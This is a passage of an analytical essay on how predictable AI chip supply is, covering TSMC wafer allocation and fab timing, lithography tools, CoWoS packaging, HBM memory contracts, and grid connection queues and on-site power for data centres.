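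A yield of 6.4 chips per wafer is low compared with the 20 or so in the earlier example of a two-die chip. This may be partly because each Rubin system also needs N3 wafers for its ordinary processors and network switches, so the 6.4 would reflect each chip's share of the whole system's silicon. An AI company that had plenty of those other chips and was short only of the main dies might get considerably more Rubin chips from the same wafers.

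1.5 million TPU v7s equal about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or a little over five months of Broadcom's TPU shipments at the third-quarter 2026 rate. The 5% case gives about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly one month of shipments.

If phones used all of the 40% of N3 output that AI didn't, total output would be about 1.1 million wafers and AI's share about 655,000. Computers also use some of that 40%, so both real figures must be higher. Moving 5% of phone wafers to AI would therefore raise AI's supply by at most 3%, and moving 25% would raise it by at most 17%. Both increases are within the margin of a forecast that aims to be right within a factor of 1.25.

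Much larger changes are possible in principle, but the potential gain is shrinking as AI takes up more of N3. When AI has 60% of N3, taking the rest would increase its supply by 67%, but at 86% it would add only 16%. An AI company that wanted more N3 wafers in 2027 would have few phone chips left to displace.

Accounts differ on how willing TSMC is to take wafers from phone makers. Chiam and colleagues think it gives AI customers clear priority, because their chips are large, expensive and the main source of its growth. Wei denied in April that TSMC favours some customers over others. Phone makers might also give up wafers by choice. Chiam and colleagues saw signs that expensive memory would push phone sales down by 10% or more in 2026, though Wei said TSMC mostly supplies high-end phones, whose buyers care less about price.

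Phone makers seem to have given up only a little wafer supply so far. TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips fell from about $10.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to about $9.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Smartphone chips' share of its revenue fell more sharply, from 32% to 21%, mainly because revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose by about $13 billion. But phone makers are moving to the more expensive N2 process, so they may have given up more N3 wafers than these figures suggest.

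Chiam and colleagues note that the extra chips in their scenarios would also need memory and packaging, so their chip counts are upper limits.

### An early fab and a late announcement

In April, TSMC expected volume production at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027. On its October call, it said the third quarter of 2027, which is slightly earlier than planned but still inside the April window. This is one of two items from the call that seem to challenge the idea that lead times fix total wafer supply, but a forecaster who had used the whole window would not have been wrong.

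Small changes to one fab's opening date hardly affect the world total, and they affect output more in the year after the opening than in the opening year. Suppose, as an invented example, that the fab's output rises in a straight line to 20,000 wafers a month over 18 months. If production starts at the beginning of August 2027 instead of November, the fab makes about 14,000 wafers that year instead of 2,000, and about 147,000 in 2028 instead of 107,000. The extra 40,000 wafers in 2028 would be less than 4% of the N3 output that Chiam and colleagues' figures imply for 2026.

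The further N3 fab in Tainan, which was not part of the April plan, is a harder case. TSMC announced it on 15 October 2026, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, only 14 to 20 months later. That is well short of Wei's two to three years and about as long as the Arizona fab takes to go from a finished building to volume production.

The evidence is mixed on whether TSMC had already started the building, as this would suggest. Liu described the news as a decision to build another factory, and Wei said that strong demand had prompted it. Two days after the call, 黃 reported that the city's economic development chief had described the fab as still to be built. The city government was also promising help with water and power and faster handling of the construction paperwork, which a nearly complete building would probably not need.

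However, TSMC said in July that it was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years, and it gave the same number in October, after adding the Tainan fab. The unchanged number is consistent with TSMC having already planned the building and now assigned it to N3, as it did in Japan. This is weak evidence, since TSMC may not have updated the number. TSMC might also build faster in Tainan than in Arizona. It has already completed 20 wafer and packaging plants in the science park there, so it has experienced contractors and nearby staff.

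If the building was already under way, lead times are as long as Wei says, but outsiders learn very late which process a building will be used for. If TSMC is starting from bare ground, its shortest lead time for an established process is under two years, and a forecaster's upper limit on N3 wafer supply holds for less time than Wei's figures suggest. I think the building was somewhat more likely to have been under way already, mainly because the schedule is so short.

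Either way, the surprise has little effect on the accuracy of forecasts for the next year and a half, because the new fab can't add to wafer supply before 2028. It will still be early in its ramp for most of that year. A forecast made in September 2026 would have been slightly too low for 2028 and clearly too low for 2029.

TSMC may also be able to skip part of the construction. Wei said in October that TSMC was discussing whether it could use capacity at Musk's Terafab, on the condition that it ran the plant. These were only talks, but a building that someone else has paid for would shorten TSMC's lead time just as an empty shell of its own would.

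### The supply of lithography machines

ASML's output of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines limits how fast any company can expand leading-edge production. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that ASML had announced the day before that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028. Until that expansion arrives, chipmakers can't receive more machines than ASML can make, however many they order, and TSMC has to compete with Samsung and Intel for them.

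TSMC said in July that it planned with its tool suppliers well in advance and saw no bottleneck to its expansion. By October its chief financial officer acknowledged that equipment was in short supply, though he again said that early planning had prepared the company. A newer type of EUV machine won't change the equipment situation soon, because TSMC intends to adopt it only in 2030.

The number of machines does not translate directly into a number of wafers. An EUV machine exposes one layer of a wafer at a time, and a wafer goes through once for each layer that needs it. If there are $M$ machines, each makes $r$ exposures a year, and each wafer has $n$ EUV layers, the most wafers they can process in a year is:

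$$W_{\max} = \frac{M \times r}{n}$$

As an invented example, 100 machines that each make a million exposures a year can process at most 5 million wafers a year if each wafer needs 20 layers. Cutting the number of layers to 16 raises the limit to 6.25 million, as much as adding 25 machines would. N3E, the version of N3 that most customers adopted, uses far fewer EUV layers than the original, according to Chiam and colleagues. Newer processes may need more layers, which would lower the limit.

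ASML's plans can rule out very fast growth in total leading-edge wafers, but they limit the supply of AI chips only loosely. AI companies could double their use of EUV machines without ASML making any more if other customers used them less.

### How far ahead a fab decision reaches

The fabs and tools that a specialist can count give a useful ceiling on total wafers from an established process for about two years, because a fab that TSMC decides on today is unlikely to make many wafers sooner than that, even on the fast schedule in Tainan. Within those two years, running fabs harder and converting capacity between processes could plausibly change N3 output by 10–30%. A forecast in the middle of that range would usually be within a factor of 1.2 of actual output if companies finished their committed fabs roughly on time.

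Wafer supply in the third year is less certain. Most of the fabs that will matter are already under construction, but TSMC can still add one, bring one forward or change the process it will run. Beyond the third year, knowing what is under construction mainly helps rule out early supply. 三立新聞網 reported in *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀* (2026) that TSMC has broken ground on its fifth Arizona fab. On Wei's figures, that fab will produce no wafers before the second half of 2028 and may not reach full output until 2030 or 2031.

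AI's wafer supply has been predictable over a shorter horizon than total supply, probably about a year. Someone who knew every N3 fab and tool in early 2025 could have made a decent forecast of total N3 output for 2027. To forecast AI's part of it, they would also have needed to know that AI's share would rise from a minority to something like 86%, which they could not have learned from fab construction.

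Uncertainty about how TSMC divides its wafers is shrinking on N3, because few are left to shift from other products to AI. AI's maximum supply of N3 wafers in 2027 is therefore almost as certain as the maximum total supply. But AI chips will move to N2, where phone makers are also large customers, and TSMC expects its annual capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027. How it divides those wafers will strongly affect AI compute in 2028, and it can still change the division long after the fabs are complete.

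## How quickly packaging and memory capacity can grow

A working logic die needs memory and a package before it becomes an AI chip. TSMC can add a packaging line in about a year, much faster than it can build a fab, so construction time limits packaging capacity only about that far ahead. A new memory plant takes several years to build, but memory makers can change how much of their output is HBM well before one opens.

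### What a packaging line needs

A CoWoS line needs a cleanroom, many tools and a qualification period, in which TSMC and its customers check that the finished packages work. The tools do much coarser work than fab tools. Evertiq lists machines for electroplating metal, marking packages and placing solder balls. In one version of CoWoS that TSMC has produced in volume since 2023, the finest wires between dies are 2 micrometres wide, over a hundred times as wide as the finest wires on an N3 die.

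TSMC can save construction time by converting an existing building. For its AP8 plant in southern Taiwan, it took over a factory from the display maker Innolux. TweakTown's *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant* reported that tools would start arriving in April 2025 and that TSMC would have 2,000 machines in place by the end of the year. So equipping even a very large plant should take about nine months once the building is ready.

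A new site takes longer, though TSMC overlaps the steps. It was buying tools for a packaging plant in Chiayi while the site was still entering environmental review, according to TweakTown's *TSMC is already buying equipment for two CoWoS advanced packaging plants*. Qin and Yang (2026) reported in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that the first plant there was in mass production by July 2026 and that TSMC was preparing to open a second.

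These plants may add less to AI chip supply than you would expect from their number. *CoWoS capacity utilization reportedly only 60% amid AI boom* (Chen and Chen) says that TSMC had assigned the first Chiayi building to a packaging line for Apple and did not intend the site mainly for CoWoS. If TSMC kept to that plan, the first plant to open there does not package AI chips.

Tools now take up most of the lead time. In July 2026 the wait for packaging tools was at least seven to nine months, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), and TSMC had not yet finished dividing its orders among toolmakers. If it placed an order at the end of August, the tools would arrive between the end of March and the end of May 2027 at the earliest, and would then need to be installed and qualified. Some of the packaging capacity that the industry expected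 for 2027 was therefore not yet a commitment less than six months before the year began, so even a specialist who could see every signed order would have had to guess at TSMC's intentions.

TSMC's head of advanced packaging, Jun He, said in September 2025 that the company sometimes had to complete an expansion in a year, or even reach peak capacity within three quarters. According to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Advanced Packaging Ramp to Three Quarters, Stresses Local Equipment* (2025), TSMC does this by ordering tools while a chip is still in development and adjusting them later. Three quarters is barely longer than the wait for tools alone, so Jun He was probably counting from some point after TSMC ordered them.

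### Why packaging grows faster than wafer supply

Fabs depend on toolmakers in Europe, the United States and Japan, including ASML. For packaging, TSMC can buy much more from Taiwanese companies, which are close by and can modify a tool quickly. Packaging also costs less. TSMC planned to spend 10–20% of its 2026 budget, or roughly $6–13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask-making and some other items combined. It planned to spend 70–80%, or about $42–51 billion, on advanced processes. On TSMC's July call, Wei said the company moves money between fabs and packaging depending on where the bottleneck is. He also said that testing machines were in short supply because some newer products need more testing, so a lack of testers can delay even a well-equipped packaging line.

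Some tools can move from one kind of packaging to another. When AI demand first surged, TSMC converted a line at Longtan from InFO, an older packaging method, to CoWoS because both can use some of the same equipment.

A new packaging method takes far longer to bring into production than another CoWoS line. TSMC is developing CoPoS, which builds packages on large panels instead of round wafers. TrendForce's *TSMC Advances Panel-Level Packaging, CoPoS Pilot Line Reportedly Set for June Completion* (2026) put the start of tool deliveries for the pilot line in February 2026 and the ramp in 2028–29. A forecaster can therefore rule out large-scale CoPoS output in 2027.

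A short lead time also lets TSMC wait before committing, which leaves forecasters fewer commitments to count. Chen and Chen reported in 2025 that TSMC was using only 60% of its CoWoS capacity, but Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers alone used roughly 80–85% after the early-2025 shortage eased. Chen and Chen also found signs that TSMC was holding back on tool purchases. Toolmakers had orders for the next six to twelve months but expected slower business after that. By July 2026, packaging was so tight that, in Wei's words, it "limits my customers' growth". Cautious tool orders in 2025 would have reduced capacity at about that time, although demand had also risen.

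Packaging capacity in wafers is also an imperfect guide to the number of chips, because designers keep making packages larger to fit in more logic and memory. They measure package size in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC's standard silicon interposers have reached 3.3 reticles, and according to 张's transcript of the October call, Wei said that 5-reticle packages are now in volume production. Going from 3.3 to 5 reticles cuts the number of packages per wafer by about a third. Each larger package should hold more computing power, so compute per wafer should fall by less.

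### Packaging outside TSMC

Companies that can't get enough CoWoS capacity can turn to other suppliers. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that by July 2026 shortages at TSMC were pushing work to other foundries and to outside assembly and testing firms. Two of the largest such firms are ASE, in Taiwan, and Amkor, in the United States. Chiam and colleagues note that both have done CoWoS work before, and that Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200s for China when export licences looked likely.

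Intel's EMIB connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the base of the package, under the dies' edges, whereas CoWoS puts all the dies on one large interposer. Amazon and Google are adopting EMIB to different degrees for Trainium and the TPU. When analysts asked TSMC's Wei about a newer version, EMIB-T, he welcomed it, because TSMC can sell more wafers if someone else packages them.

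Switching a finished design to EMIB takes time because the connections between the dies have to change. Jun He said that, for new products, the time from final design to mass production and packaging had fallen from seven quarters to three. A company that switched would probably have to repeat most of that process, which would take roughly nine months at the new pace or 21 at the old one, plus redesign time. Moving a CoWoS design to ASE or Amkor should be quicker because the design can stay much the same. But the outside firm still has to qualify its line, and if it lacks tools, it may have to wait for them in the same queue as TSMC.

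Within a year, EMIB adds capacity mainly for chips that designers have already adapted to it. After that, it matters more, and Intel's expansion plans become as important to a packaging forecast as TSMC's.

### Memory wafers and stacks

HBM is made on the same wafers as ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. To make more HBM, a memory maker therefore needs either more DRAM cleanroom space or fewer wafers for other products, since extra stacking equipment doesn't help without dies to stack.

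Each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues, and the ratio is approaching four with the newest generation, HBM4. HBM dies are bigger because they need room for the vertical connections, and one bad layer can make a whole stack fail. If each layer has a 99% chance of working, about 89% of twelve-layer stacks will work, compared with 92% of eight-layer ones. Samsung expects the ratio to rise further. It said in October that its next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, would have larger dies and more wiring steps (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*).

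Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM made up about 9% of 2026 DRAM demand in bits. Because HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit, it takes up about 22% of the wafers. Most DRAM wafers still go to other products, and memory makers can switch some of them to HBM, but each one then yields only a third as many bits. If sales of phones, computers and other consumer devices fell by 25%, the memory this freed would equal almost 80% of 2026 HBM demand in bits. The same wafers would yield only enough HBM to meet about 27% of that demand. A 10% fall would free enough wafers to meet about 11%, and Chiam and colleagues think memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10–15%.

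The wafer ratio also rules out some forecasts of compute. If HBM output had to grow 2.5-fold in a year to match the flow of AI compute, while the ratio rose from three to four, HBM would need about 75% of today's DRAM wafers, or about 60% if the industry's wafer capacity grew by a quarter. Neither share is plausible within a year. Compute can keep growing at that rate only if designers get much more of it from each bit of memory.

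AI companies can also use shorter stacks. Some of SK Hynix's customers are moving from twelve layers to eight, which the company described as a way to get more stacks out of limited supply. Twelve million good dies make 1 million twelve-layer stacks or 1.5 million eight-layer ones, so an AI company could build up to 50% more chips from the same dies if it accepted less memory in each. The loss may be fairly small, because if each die in the new generation holds a third more data, an eight-layer stack holds 89% as much as the old twelve-layer one. So a forecaster who knew the exact number of HBM wafers could still be far off on the number of AI chips.

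### New plants and sold-out years

SK Hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju, South Korea, should reach full capacity by the end of 2026. Its next large additions are its first fab in Yongin, which will account for part of a sharp rise in spending in 2027, and a later plant in Cheongju called M17. 권 and 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* that SK Hynix is bringing forward construction of the buildings but will open the cleanrooms in stages and install tools as demand requires. Outsiders can therefore estimate SK Hynix's potential output from the buildings, but not how much of it the company has decided to produce.

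All three major memory suppliers expect shortages to last. SK Hynix told investors in October that supply would fall short through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Samsung expects a tight market in 2028 because new plants and tools take time to come into use. Micron expects supply to become even tighter in 2027 and 2028 (Evertiq, 2026, *Memory boom*). Companies negotiating contracts have an interest in making memory sound scarce, but it's hard to see how Micron could have reached a gross margin of 87% without a real shortage.

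SK Hynix also said that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, counting both contracted volumes and demand it was still discussing with customers. Signed contracts with 14 customers cover a little over 50% of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. These contracts usually run for five years and require deposits or similar guarantees. Prices can move within an agreed range, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* that SK Hynix plans to keep its uncontracted capacity flexible so that it can respond to the market.

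These contracts help only a little in forecasting HBM supply. "Sold out" means that the output has buyers, but output can still be higher or lower than planned. For example, SK Hynix's HBM4 yield was above plan in 2026, which gives it more stacks from the same wafers. A figure for total capacity also doesn't show how a company will divide it between HBM and other memory.

The annual HBM negotiations are more useful because they fix volumes for HBM itself. By the end of October 2026 both SK Hynix and Samsung had sold their HBM for 2027, about two months before the year began.

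Contracts for other kinds of memory can also make HBM supply more predictable. Once Samsung has promised wafers to a carmaker, for example, it is harder to move them to HBM, even if an AI company offers more for them. Samsung has signed long-term contracts with 10 large customers and is negotiating with 10 more, including makers of phones, cars and network equipment. It aims to have 60–70% of its 2030 capacity under contract.

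### When ordinary memory pays better

Memory makers choose between HBM and ordinary DRAM partly by comparing what a wafer earns. If $p_H$ is the price of a bit of HBM, $p_D$ the price of a bit of ordinary DRAM and $r$ the number of times more wafer capacity HBM needs per bit, then, leaving aside other costs, a wafer earns more as HBM when:

$$\frac{p_H}{r} > p_D$$

As an invented example, suppose a wafer yields 30 units of ordinary memory or 10 units of HBM. At $1 a unit for ordinary memory and $4 for HBM, the wafer earns $30 as ordinary memory or $40 as HBM. If the price of ordinary memory doubles while a contract holds HBM at $4, the wafer earns $60 as ordinary memory but still $40 as HBM. The maker then has a reason to move every uncommitted wafer from HBM to ordinary memory, and it can do so without changing total capacity. If $r$, the number of ordinary units a wafer yields for each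 HBM unit, rises from three to four, the HBM price needed to match ordinary memory rises by another third.

In 2026, ordinary DRAM prices rose so fast that margins on it approached or exceeded those on contracted HBM, according to Chiam and colleagues. Until then, HBM's higher margins had given memory makers a clear reason to expand it. Chiam and colleagues expected that AI companies would have to pay more than their contract prices for any extra supply.

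The 2027 negotiations have partly corrected this. SK Hynix said that the new prices reflect the greater value of HBM4 and that the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM will narrow significantly (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). HBM will still be less profitable, so SK Hynix has little reason to make much more of it in 2027 than it has agreed to supply. The agreed volumes are therefore probably a good forecast of its actual output.

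Money from AI companies could increase memory capacity in later years. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for ASML machines, according to Epoch AI. This would not speed up construction much, but it could lead SK Hynix to commit to plants it would otherwise put off.

### How the bottleneck moved

In July 2023, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) named CoWoS packaging as the main limit on AI chips, and TSMC was placing rush orders for packaging tools. Three years later, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS capacity were all in short supply. The scarcest input changed several times between those two reports.

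| Period | Scarcest input | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 to mid-2024 | Packaging | Patel and colleagues expected the GPU shortage to last through the second quarter of 2024 |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Packaging | Epoch AI estimated that four designers used nearly all CoWoS capacity |
| Rest of 2025 | HBM | The same designers used nearly all HBM by the second half of the year |
| March 2026 | N3 wafers, then memory | Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing |
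| July to October 2026 | Packaging, wafers and HBM all short | Wei said packaging limited customers' growth, and SK Hynix said that customers wanted over twice the HBM it could supply |

Packaging went from an easing constraint to one that limited growth within four months. One likely reason is that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of wafers it expects to make. Chiam and colleagues point out that it has no reason to build CoWoS lines for wafers that don't exist. But TSMC got more N3 wafers than usual out of its existing fabs, so the packaging capacity in the original plan would have been too small. In March, a forecaster could have predicted CoWoS capacity correctly but still been wrong about whether it would limit supply in July.

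The same problem arose in 2025, when HBM became the limit on AI chip output. Even a correct prediction of TSMC's CoWoS expansion that year could have led someone to overestimate how much output would grow.

Small errors in separate forecasts can also combine into an overestimate, because the scarcest input limits output. Suppose wafers, memory and packaging are each expected to be enough for 100,000 chips, but each independently turns out to be enough for either 90,000 or 110,000, with equal probability. Each forecast is off by only 10%, but the industry makes 110,000 chips only if all three inputs exceed their forecasts, which has a one in eight chance. Otherwise it makes 90,000. Average output is therefore 92,500 chips, fewer than the 100,000 a forecaster would predict by using the central estimate for every input.

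Real errors probably do less damage than this, because suppliers adjust to one another and designers can change how much memory they use. But three specialists who each know one input well would still have to combine their forecasts to predict total supply.

### How far ahead each input is predictable

Someone who can see TSMC's tool orders can probably predict CoWoS capacity to within a factor of 1.25 for about a year. Outsiders can probably do so for only six to nine months, because they learn of orders late and from unnamed sources. Beyond a year, TSMC can add lines it has not yet ordered, and EMIB and outside firms can add further packaging capacity.

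Total DRAM wafer capacity can be predicted about two years ahead. SK Hynix's early construction of fab shells will not shorten this period much at first, because the company must still order and install the tools. Epoch AI estimates that this takes about two years in an existing fab.

HBM supply, measured in bits, has a shorter forecast horizon. It is 12 to 14 months just after suppliers and customers negotiate the next year's volumes, and it shrinks until the next annual negotiations. In late 2026, a specialist can forecast 2027 fairly well, but forecasting 2028 means guessing how many wafers memory makers will allocate to HBM and how many bits each wafer will yield.

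The number of AI chips that this memory can supply is the hardest to predict, because using eight-layer stacks instead of twelve-layer ones could raise it by as much as half. Designers have to choose the stacks before a chip enters production, which is about nine months ahead at the pace Jun He described.

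## How far ahead power and data centre sites can be seen

Finished chips need a site with power, and connecting a large site to the grid can take years. This supports the argument's first premise, that new capacity is slow to arrive. The second premise, that companies can do little in the meantime, holds less well for electricity, because developers who could not wait for the grid have installed their own power plants and moved into old industrial buildings.

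### Two different queues

Power plants and data centres wait in separate queues to connect to the grid, and the figures for one are a poor guide to the other. The queue for power plants is better documented. Grid operators study each proposed plant to establish what new transmission equipment it would need and who would pay for it, as Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) explains. The median time in this queue rose from 20 months in 2005 to 60 months in 2025, according to the business association Advanced Energy United (2026).

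Developers never build most of these plants. They withdrew 77% of the capacity that entered the queue between 2000 and 2019, and about 13% reached commercial operation, according to *US Interconnection Queue Status* (2026), a summary of Berkeley Lab's data. In 2025 they withdrew more than 750 GW, the American Public Power Association reported.

A data centre needs a large-load connection to draw power from the grid. It doesn't usually have to wait for a particular power plant, but its region needs enough generation overall. In Texas, companies added about 23 GW of generation between 2024 and 2025. Requests for large-load connections there rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

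### From request to electricity

Under Texas's recently rewritten process for large loads, a developer first asks to connect a site to the grid run by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. A state law, Senate Bill 6, requires the developer to pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and show that it controls the land. Utilities can ask for more. AEP Texas asks for proof of financial capability, upfront money for construction and disclosure of any overlapping requests, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

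Engineers then study whether the grid can carry the new load. ERCOT used to study sites of 75 MW or more one at a time, in order of arrival, but now studies them in batches. Developers had until July 2026 to qualify for the first batch, called Batch Zero, and ERCOT plans to tell them in April 2027 how many megawatts each can have. Anyone who missed the deadline must wait for the next batch, and ERCOT may not start preparing that study until June 2027, according to LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*.

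To keep its allocation, a developer must sign a connection agreement and make financial commitments. The energy consultancy Enverus puts the required security at $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW site. That is less than 0.2% of the site's total cost, which Epoch AI puts at about $30 billion, so the security would hardly stop a rich developer from withdrawing.

The utility then builds the lines, substations and transformers the site needs, and ERCOT approves the site to energise, or switch on its supply. The site may still draw little power for some time. ERCOT counts a site as operating only when it is fully operational, and measures it by the highest load it has ever drawn, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). In March 2026 ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW to energise but had recorded only 3,883 MW in operation, according to LLI Radar's *ERCOT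 · Large-load interconnection · the public record*.

In Texas, a developer waits about nine months to learn how much power it can have, and any grid upgrades come after that. Connecting takes much longer elsewhere, and waits have reached 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) for SemiAnalysis. A forecaster can be fairly sure that a site joining one of those queues today will not run on grid power before 2033.

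### Why queue totals overstate supply

By mid-2026 developers had asked ERCOT to connect more than 438 GW of large loads, nearly 90% of it for data centres, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). If developers built everything they had asked to connect, ERCOT would have to serve more than five times its record demand of 85.5 GW.

Clearly, not all of the requested projects will be built. Developers often pursue several projects in parallel to find out which gets permits and power first, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*, so several requests can stand for one data centre. Requesting power also costs little compared with building. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the roughly 410 GW in the April queue as phantom demand. Enverus expected only 55 projects to get into Batch Zero, totalling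 21.7 GW, or about 5% of the mid-2026 total.

The queue's growth is an equally poor guide, because its almost sevenfold rise in about eighteen months mostly reflects how many developers wanted a place in line. A signed contract is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't fix the date. AEP had 41 GW of contracted load, but the timing still depended on the resources available, according to Data Center Frontier.

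The record for power plants is only a rough guide to how many large-load requests might succeed. There is no strong reason to expect the same rate for data centres, which have richer backers but also more duplicate requests. At the 13% rate for power plants, developers would build about 57 GW of the Texas total, equal to two-thirds of the state's record demand. Sites that have land, permits and equipment are a better starting point for a forecast.

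### Waiting for transformers and turbines

Even a site with a signed connection agreement needs transformers, which convert the grid's high voltage to the lower voltages data centres use. Before 2020, transformers took 24 to 30 months to arrive, but some now take up to five years, according to figures from the research firm Sightline Climate in The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace part of the delay to the bushings, small components for a device that adjusts the transformer's voltage. Suppliers quote three to five years for the bushings, and the transformer can't ship without them.

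Several large equipment makers, including GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy, have already sold the next three to four years of output from their main product lines. Gas turbines also take several years to arrive, which fits with Google paying deposits in 2026 on turbines for 2028 and 2029. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, 2025), the three largest turbine makers expected to sell about 100 GW of generating capacity over five years, or about 20 GW a year for all their customers, not just data centres.

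Companies can build a data centre in 12 to 18 months, even though a transformer can take five years to arrive, because they order the equipment before they have settled on a building. The large cloud companies now reserve transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site, and buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue. If one buyer drops out, the manufacturer gives the place to the next.

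The quoted wait therefore applies to a newcomer ordering today, and it can badly mislead someone forecasting next year's data centres. The manufacturers' total output is a better guide, and it changes slowly because expanding a factory takes two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028. Turbine makers also have reason to be cautious about expanding. They did so during a surge in electricity demand in the early 2000s, and the overcapacity left when the surge collapsed almost ruined them.

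Imports from Chinese manufacturers are relieving shortages of high-end electrical equipment in the United States, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, who think xAI probably uses Chinese transformers or circuit breakers. A forecaster who counted only the output of Western factories would set the ceiling too low.

### Getting power sooner

AI companies will pay a lot to get power sooner. Power generation makes up only about 7% of a data centre's cost, according to Dwarkesh Patel and Dean, and the chips lose nearly all their value in three years. On Epoch AI's figures, a 1 GW site costs about $30 billion, including about $20 billion for servers and networking. If that equipment has already been bought but sits idle, it loses about $560 million in value a month. Paying twice as much for generation would add about $2.1 billion, which the company would recover if the power arrived four months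 sooner.

The most direct way to do this is to build on-site generation, usually from natural gas. Enverus identified 23 projects in Texas, totalling about 12 GW, that had bypassed the grid queue this way. Estimates of its importance elsewhere depend on what analysts count. Sightline found that just 3% of the data centres due in 2026 would use only on-site power. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that nearly half of all announced capacity, whatever its date, is at sites that would use on-site power, either alone or with a grid connection. Those projects are few but very large.

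Generating power on site avoids the queue for a grid connection but brings other delays. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a campus for OpenAI in New Mexico that would run on gas turbines. State regulators doubted that its emissions would stay under the limit for a simpler permit, and they ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026, but these still needed gas from a new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and the federal regulator opened a full review.

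Knuhtsen and colleagues then moved their forecast for the site's first power from 2027 to 2029. In June Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver to its customer in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that the whole campus, with 1,750 MW for computing equipment, will be complete in 2028. These dates conflict, even though the site is one of the largest and most closely watched in the world.

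Developers can also reuse industrial sites. Google's first data centre of its own was across from a former aluminium plant, and cloud companies have long bought sites with the power equipment of old steel mills and car factories. OpenAI's site in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably use the substation of an existing Foxconn plant, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*, but Epoch expects no more than 0.3 GW there. Old factories with spare power can help developers build quickly, but few could support a gigawatt campus.

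Flexible-use agreements might free up much more. Most power lines have spare capacity except during peak demand. A Duke University study, which Dwarkesh Patel and Dean cite, estimated that the US grid could take 76 GW of new load if data centres cut their use 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year. That is several times the data centre capacity the country adds each year. In June 2026 ERCOT created a route for sites that let it reduce their power use when local lines are full.

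The 76 GW is potential capacity that becomes usable only once grid operators change their rules and data centres accept the interruptions. A rule change needs far less construction than a new power line, so counting substations under construction could underestimate how quickly the maximum number of powered sites can rise.

### The 122-day data centre

Colossus is the strongest example of a data centre built fast enough to surprise a forecaster. xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that others had told it to expect the build to take 24 months. It finished the first phase in 122 days, then doubled the site to 200,000 chips in another 92.

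xAI saved time by retrofitting a warehouse instead of putting up a new building, and by generating power on site instead of waiting for a full grid connection. It must also have secured the chips early. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of them usually takes about half a year, which is longer than the whole construction period. The 122 days therefore probably leave out some of the preparation, and a specialist who had heard about the chip order could have had more warning than the construction time suggests.

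Colossus 1, which xAI built in four months, uses about 300 MW, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*. Colossus 2 is larger and took longer. xAI arranged gas turbines and batteries for it through the energy company Solaris and planned to reach 1 GW within 12 months of starting construction in early 2025. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that it took about 16 months. This is still quick compared with the range of 1 to 3.6 years that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives for the sites it tracked.

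Colossus was also small compared with the whole market, opening with 100,000 H100s. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, enough to fill twenty sites of that size. A company in a hurry can surprise forecasters with a few hundred megawatts, but many companies could do so at once only if there were plenty of empty warehouses and spare turbines, and most of the turbines are already sold.

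### Was half of 2026 delayed or cancelled?

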